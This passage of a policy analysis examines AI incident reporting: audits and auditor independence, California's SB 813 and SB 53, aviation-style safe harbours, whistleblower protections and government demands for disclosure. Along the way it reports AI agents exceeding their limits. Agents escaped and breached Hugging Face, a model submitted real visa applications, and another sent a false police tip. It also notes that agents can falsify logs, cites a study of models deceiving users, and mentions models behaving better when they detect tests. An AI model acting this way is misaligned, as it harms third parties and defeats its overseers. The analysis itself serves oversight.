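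Reviews can also change what a company publishes. After METR criticised the research section of Anthropic's February report, Anthropic planned revisions, which METR (2026) assessed in an updated review. METR published both versions of its review with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see that the original criticism came before the planned revisions.

### Who chose, who paid and who could publish

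The table compares the arrangements, including the voluntary audits that California's new law envisages.

| Audit | Who chose the auditor | Who paid | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The auditor reported to the factory and the regulator |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Same as the old system |
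| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models | METR published; OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the scope and terms |
| October review of Anthropic's report | Anthropic | METR's standard policy is to take no payment | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| Audit under California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may pay market rates, but not for a particular result | The law doesn't require anyone to publish the findings |

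METR's policy of refusing fees removes the financial pressure that corrupted Gujarat's audits. But companies still decide who may investigate them and what investigators may examine, so even an evaluator that takes no money needs an invitation for its next investigation.

### California's SB 813

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments of AI risks (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their technical expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. It must also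 set procedures for suspending or removing organizations that do poor or dishonest work.

The law doesn't require developers to hire one of these organisations, and it doesn't give the organisations a right to see developers' records, so auditors will have only the access their clients grant. Each organisation must send the state a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding, but the report doesn't have to list its audits or their findings. A developer could therefore commission three audits and publish only the best one, much as companies did with their private variants on Chatbot Arena. The state could make this harder by asking each organisation how many audits it started, how many it finished and how many its clients published.

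An audit may also be narrow in scope. The law defines an audit as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. State officials decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold, so an auditor could truthfully certify that a company had reported everything the law required, even if a similar breach stayed secret.

Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers more in return for taking part. In 2025 the bill would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise, according to the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists an organisation called Fathom as the bill's source. A later draft dropped the presumption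 and proposed a new state commission, but the legislature abandoned that too.

Dropping the presumption was sensible, because keeping it would have given developers a strong reason to seek out the most lenient certifier, as Gujarat's factories did. Under the final law, an audit that meets a recognised standard is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome. But developers now have less reason to get an audit at all.

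Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. An earlier draft, summarised by LegiList, contained rules for auditors who had recently worked for the company they were auditing, and barred auditors from retaliating against whistleblowers on their own staff. In 2025, the agency that would run the register estimated the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year (Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025)).

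Neither law adopts the central features of the Gujarat experiment. Developers will still choose their auditors and may still pay them directly, and SB 813 doesn't require anyone to repeat part of an auditor's work. The ban on payment for favourable results is useful but limited, because an auditor still has a reason to report favourably if it knows that an unfavourable report will lose it the client.

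### Are there enough auditors?

If every large developer had to be audited, there would soon be too few auditors. The Hugging Face investigation occupied three specialists, and METR was also assessing Anthropic that autumn. Earlier in the year, METR's pilot assessment had covered four companies at once. Assigning auditors at random would also achieve little if only one organisation were available.

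In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the new system in both years than the researchers could use. Decent pay and clear rules may bring more people into AI auditing as well. But Gujarat's auditors needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and engineering, which many people have. Far fewer people can reconstruct what 1,200 AI agents did over several days, and AI developers employ many of those who can. Routine audits could start with simpler work that doesn't need a specialist in AI behaviour, such as checking lists of tests against computing records.

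### Can auditors stay independent?

METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies and that it was aware its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it suppressed a finding. Still, many readers would worry if a financial auditor admitted the same about a bank.

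METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed, and Anthropic has continued to give it access, which is evidence against outright capture. The company gave METR extensive non-public data for the November assessment, even after the criticism of its February report. But this is the record of one developer that agreed to reviews. A company that expected a damaging report could choose not to invite reviewers, so the published reviews are a selected sample.

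### Secrecy

Privacy, security and trade secrets are good reasons to keep some material confidential, but OpenAI took this caution quite far. It limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld part of the name that one agent had given itself.

These concerns justify limits on what auditors publish more than limits on what they see. An auditor who has read everything can at least say whether the redactions change the conclusion. Similarly, SB 813 lets auditors remove trade secrets and security details from their own reports to the state, but they must describe and justify what they removed, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The rule would be more valuable if it covered the audits' findings.

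### False assurance

A bad audit can be worse than none, because a certificate makes people less careful. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for airborne particles. The regulator knew enough to distrust the audits and barely read them. An agency new to AI might believe similar reports.

A clean audit should reassure an official more if the audit was likely to catch a problem. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a developer is hiding a serious failure. If the audit would catch 90 percent of such failures, a clean result lowers the chance to 2.4 percent. If it would catch only 30 percent, perhaps because the developer chose the dates and the records, the same clean certificate lowers the chance only to 15 percent.

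This objection applies strongly to certificates but only weakly to audits. METR states in its reports what the investigators saw, what they agreed not to examine and who could edit the text, so a careful reader can tell that the Hugging Face investigation doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards work. But many people will read only that OpenAI had an independent investigation. An auditor could reduce the risk of misunderstanding by putting the exclusions next to the conclusion in the first paragraph, and a regulator could refuse to give credit for any audit whose terms it hadn't seen.

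## Rules and data sources that make omissions harder

Audits miss some failures, so a company that hides one may not be caught. A company has an incentive to hide a failure when the gain from hiding it exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

Suppose a developer would save $10 million in repairs and lost sales by staying quiet about an incident, and there is a 5 percent chance that anyone finds out. Only a penalty above $200 million would deter it (10 ÷ 0.05). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, which makes the expected penalty at most $50,000. Even if detection were certain, the company would still save $9 million by staying quiet.

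An earlier version of SB 53 set a maximum penalty of $10 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the reduction among changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. The final penalty clause covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for them.

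Losses other than fines can also deter omissions. Cruise lost far more from the suspension of its permits than from its penalties, and an AI developer could likewise lose customers or face lawsuits. But these losses also depend on someone discovering the omission. If the chance of detection rose from 5 to 50 percent, a total cost of just over $20 million would be enough to deter the company in the example.

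### When reporting brings punishment

Much of a company's gain from hiding an incident comes from avoiding the cost of reporting it, and officials control part of that cost. If an agency fined every company that reported an incident $5 million, the gain from hiding one in the example would rise to $15 million, and the penalty needed to deter hiding would have to exceed $300 million. If the agency instead reduced the cost of reporting to $2 million, a penalty of just over $40 million would be enough.

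US aviation officials faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such close calls, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

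The solution was to have another agency collect the reports. Since 1976 they have gone to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* explains that NASA removes identifying information before anyone else sees a report and sends back proof of filing.

A pilot can use that proof if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA may still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot filed within ten days, didn't break the rule deliberately and has no other violation on record from the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or conduct that shows a pilot isn't competent to fly, and it doesn't protect against lawsuits. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

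The system is good at revealing hazards, such as a confusing chart or two airports with similar radio frequencies. It can't show how common they are, because nobody knows what share of close calls pilots report. The waiver also affects who reports, since a pilot who suspects that air traffic control noticed an error has more reason to file. If controllers got software that flagged every altitude error, reports of such errors would probably rise even if pilots flew as before.

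### Safe harbours for AI developers

A safe harbour is a promise of reduced penalties for those who report promptly and fully. In AI, the idea goes back at least to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a system for sharing safety information among developers, governments and outside experts.

Kolt and colleagues want recipients of the reports to have technical expertise, good security, independence and the legal authority to act on what they learn. The last requirement conflicts with the aviation model, which works partly because NASA can't act against a pilot. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries, also discusses whether reports should go to regulators or other agencies. As a compromise, a technical body could receive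 the full reports and pass on only the hazards to regulators, except in cases of serious harm.

Removing names would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Anyone in the industry could identify the company behind a report about 1,200 escaped agents.

A safe harbour must also specify which penalties it removes. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would be very useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting system, which is rightly narrower than immunity for the incident itself. A court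 could refuse to admit the report as evidence but still let an injured person demand the underlying logs.

The aviation exclusions would mostly suit AI too. A developer that deliberately broke a rule, or that reported only after a journalist called, shouldn't benefit. The deadline needs more care. If it starts at discovery, like California's 15 days, it doesn't penalise a company that may take months to discover an incident because it doesn't search its logs. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, Hoefer writes. The police complained of a delay of about two months, most of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

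Kolt and colleagues suggest two further incentives. Developers would receive other developers' safety information only if they contributed their own, and companies would pay a deposit that they got back gradually if they participated in good faith. With a deposit, the government doesn't have to collect a fine, but someone still has to notice bad faith. The sharing rule could also reward a company that submits many trivial reports and withholds embarrassing ones.

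A safe harbour would probably increase the number of reports, but they still couldn't be used to calculate rates. As with pilots, the developers most eager for protection would be those that expected to be found out anyway.

### GovAI's seven proposals

Despite existing reporting laws, the public has learned of recent AI incidents from independent researchers, companies' voluntary statements, breached companies and government testers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, makes this point and recommends seven changes. The last column gives a weakness that would remain.

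| Proposal | Omission it addresses | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Failures that happened to hurt nobody | The developer still judges what could have caused harm |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Events before release or inside the company | Minor misbehaviour in training is very common |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Facts that the company's own account leaves out | Someone must first learn of the case |
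| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Incidents whose victims can't tell whose AI was responsible | An escaped agent may hide its identity |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Incidents whose records no longer exist | Agents can falsify their own logs |
| Try out safe harbours | Failures that the company knows about but is afraid to report | Companies may report mainly what was about to come out |
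| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Repeated failures with a known cause | Checking takes expert staff |

The proposals on near misses and internal use would probably have made the most difference in the Hugging Face case, because they could have made the warning signs of late May reportable. Independent investigation would have mattered later. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, but that EU rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

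US agencies have adopted part of this approach as voluntary guidance, which developers can legally ignore. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published recommended practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. As Hoefer describes the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. A near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The late May events would probably qualify as a control incident.

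The guidance also recommends tamper-resistant logs. A company that deletes its logs too soon may miss incidents. Anthropic discovered in late September that one of its models had submitted a real visa application in May. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 90 days, it could still have found the false police tip from July, but the record of the May application would have been gone. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, but it has no similar rule for logs.

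The SAFE proposal, backed by more than 120 organisations, lists nine categories of evidence to preserve after an incident, including prompts, the agent's use of tools, its permissions and any human approvals. TinyFish observes that such a list also determines which incidents investigators can see. That is a good reason to include records of events the company dismissed.

### Employees as a check

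Employees can report what a company leaves out of its logs and public statements. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that its car had dragged a pedestrian. If 100 employees knew about an omission and each independently had a 1 percent chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one would do so is 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A penalty of $16 million would then deter the company in the opening example. If all but ten of them were too afraid to report, the chance would fall to about 10 percent and the penalty needed to deter the company would rise to about $105 million.

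SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and normally inform directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

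LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that other employees are also protected when they report a violation of the law, such as a company's failure to report an incident. They may also report misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could help against selective reporting, because a true statement can still mislead. However, the law exempts a company's statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

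The protections have several gaps:

- Contractors have none, although AI companies often use them to test for dangerous behaviour.
- A danger must exceed the law's high threshold for catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths apparently wouldn't be enough.
- The state can fine a company only up to $10,000 for retaliating. A dismissed employee can also sue, but it is unclear for how much. LawAI expects damages to be available, while Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* complains that the statute doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages.

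Early drafts of SB 53's whistleblower protections covered contractors and board members, but amendments in September 2025 removed them. The San Francisco Public Press compared the narrower protections with federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. SB 53 does protect some warnings before harm occurs, contrary to the newspaper's report, because it covers foreseeable dangers. However, few foreseeable dangers are large enough to qualify.

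Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower scope. Gandhi told the Public Press that if too many people were protected, more of them might use the protection unfairly, and that developers had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a reason to restrict where employees can take secret material, but it is a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because a contractor who reports to the attorney general reveals no more to the public than an employee would.

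### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

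The researchers published a letter disputing this. Korbak said the stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

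The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. A company can legitimately dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, but it can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. An independent reviewer would need to see what the researchers shared, read the policy and check whether OpenAI had treated similar cases the same way.

SB 53 might not have helped the three researchers even if their account is correct, because METR, a private nonprofit, isn't among the recipients the law lists. That gap matters because outside investigators rely on conversations with staff. For example, OpenAI researchers told METR about message boards that predated the period it had agreed to examine. The three said they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, future investigators may hear less about events outside the agreed scope of their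 reviews.

### Subpoenas and the White House demand

Government agencies can also compel companies to hand over evidence. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

A subpoena removes much of a company's control over what officials see. It can cover drafts and internal messages that the company would never publish, and a court can order the company to hand them over if it refuses. But officials introduce their own selection bias when they choose which companies to investigate and what to request, so two subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI can't show whether those companies have more incidents than their competitors. The documents may also stay confidential for years.

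The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, made a broader demand. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems.

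The next day, the task force said that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over the companies.

The demand is much broader than California's law, but the statement didn't specify a penalty for failing to report or define an incident, so each developer can still apply its own definition. The task force later put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, which could fix this.

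The choice of recipient is also a problem because Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's co-chairs, chairs the FTC. A company that reports an incident to the task force is therefore reporting it to the head of an agency that may be investigating the company. Anthropic's disclosure led to a public statement about "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". A competitor with a similar incident might conclude that silence was safer. The government had good reason to be annoyed that the events were months old, but it could have criticised the delay and still given Anthropic some credit for reporting them.

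Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described such cases in general terms and did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request. The State Department supplied the number of applications, and the public would have known much less if no affected party had been willing to talk.

### Records from outside the developer

**Affected companies and users.** Victims can report an event whether or not the developer classifies it as an incident. Hugging Face announced the July breach before OpenAI had connected the breach to its own agents. But victims report only what they notice, and publicity can increase the number of reports. Officials may also give these reports less attention than developers' reports. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review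 those from the public.

Researchers can also collect complaints people post online. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for cases in which AI systems deceived users, ignored instructions or pursued goals of their own. They gathered 183,420 transcripts people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, scored them, removed duplicates and identified 698 incidents. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing such behaviour rose 1.7-fold.

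This method is faster than waiting for news stories, and it can catch technical failures that no newspaper would cover. But it over-represents people who use X and enjoy posting about AI. The 698 incidents amount to 0.4 percent of the transcripts, but that isn't a failure rate, because people rarely post conversations where nothing went wrong. Growth in the use of AI agents could explain some of the increase. Screenshots can be faked, though Shaffer Shane and colleagues consider links to shared chats reliable.

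Researchers with access to a developer's logs could draw a random sample of conversations, which would avoid selective posting and provide a denominator for calculating rates. If they read 10,000 conversations and found ten with dangerous medical advice, the true rate would probably be between 0.05 and 0.18 percent. The researchers must draw the sample themselves, because a developer could leave out its worst product. The sample would still miss deleted conversations and anything that happened after a chat ended.

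Users could instead donate their chat histories, which wouldn't require the developer's permission. But volunteers may differ from other users. For example, someone who has confided in a chatbot about suicide is probably less likely to donate.

**Insurance claims** show harm that someone outside the developer considered worth paying for or disputing. They worked well for Waymo because car crashes are easy to notice and drivers generally have insurance. They would be less useful for chatbots, because a person who loses a friendship or a year of schooling has nothing to claim for, and confidential settlements can hide the details. If insurers excluded AI from their policies, claims would fall even if harms didn't.

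Insurers might also help through their prices. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* mentions estimating risks for insurance policies as one use of incident data. A developer that keeps poor records might then pay more for cover, which would give it a reason to keep better ones. But it would also have a reason to hide incidents from its insurer, unless the insurer could refuse claims over concealed failures.

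For **active surveillance** of chatbots, an agency could have testers pose as users and put the same 1,000 questions to each major chatbot every month. This would remove the effects of publicity and allow a fair comparison between companies. But scripted questions may not resemble real ones, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Alternatively, developers could run an agency's queries on their own logs and return only totals, as insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel system. That would cover real users, but the agency would have to check a sample to confirm that the developer had run the query properly.

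### Which design corrects which distortion

| Distortion | Most direct correction | What it doesn't correct |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows of a failure and hides it | Protection for employees, a safe harbour for prompt reports and a large penalty for concealment | Failures that nobody at the company has noticed |
| The company avoids looking | Outside testing, and deadlines that start when it should have found the failure | Harms that appear only after long use |
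| The legal definition is too narrow | Reports of near misses and of events in training and internal use | A developer's misjudgement of what qualifies |
| The company publishes only its favourable tests | Pre-registration and a full list of tests | A poor choice of tests |
| The company describes its own incident selectively | An independent investigation or a subpoena | Incidents that nobody outside knows about |
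| Reports rise and fall with publicity | Random samples of logs, or scripted tests | Harm that happens after the conversation |
| The harm happens outside the product | Insurance claims, and hospital or police records | Harms that nobody connects with AI |

These designs are more useful together, because an agency can check one source against another. Suppose a law required developers to report every injury that led to an insurance claim, and insurers told the agency about 40 such claims against one developer. If the developer had reported only eight of them, its reporting rate for that kind of harm would be 20 percent. The agency could ask about the 32 omissions and use that rate to interpret the developer's other reports, although injuries that don't lead to a claim probably go unreported even more often.
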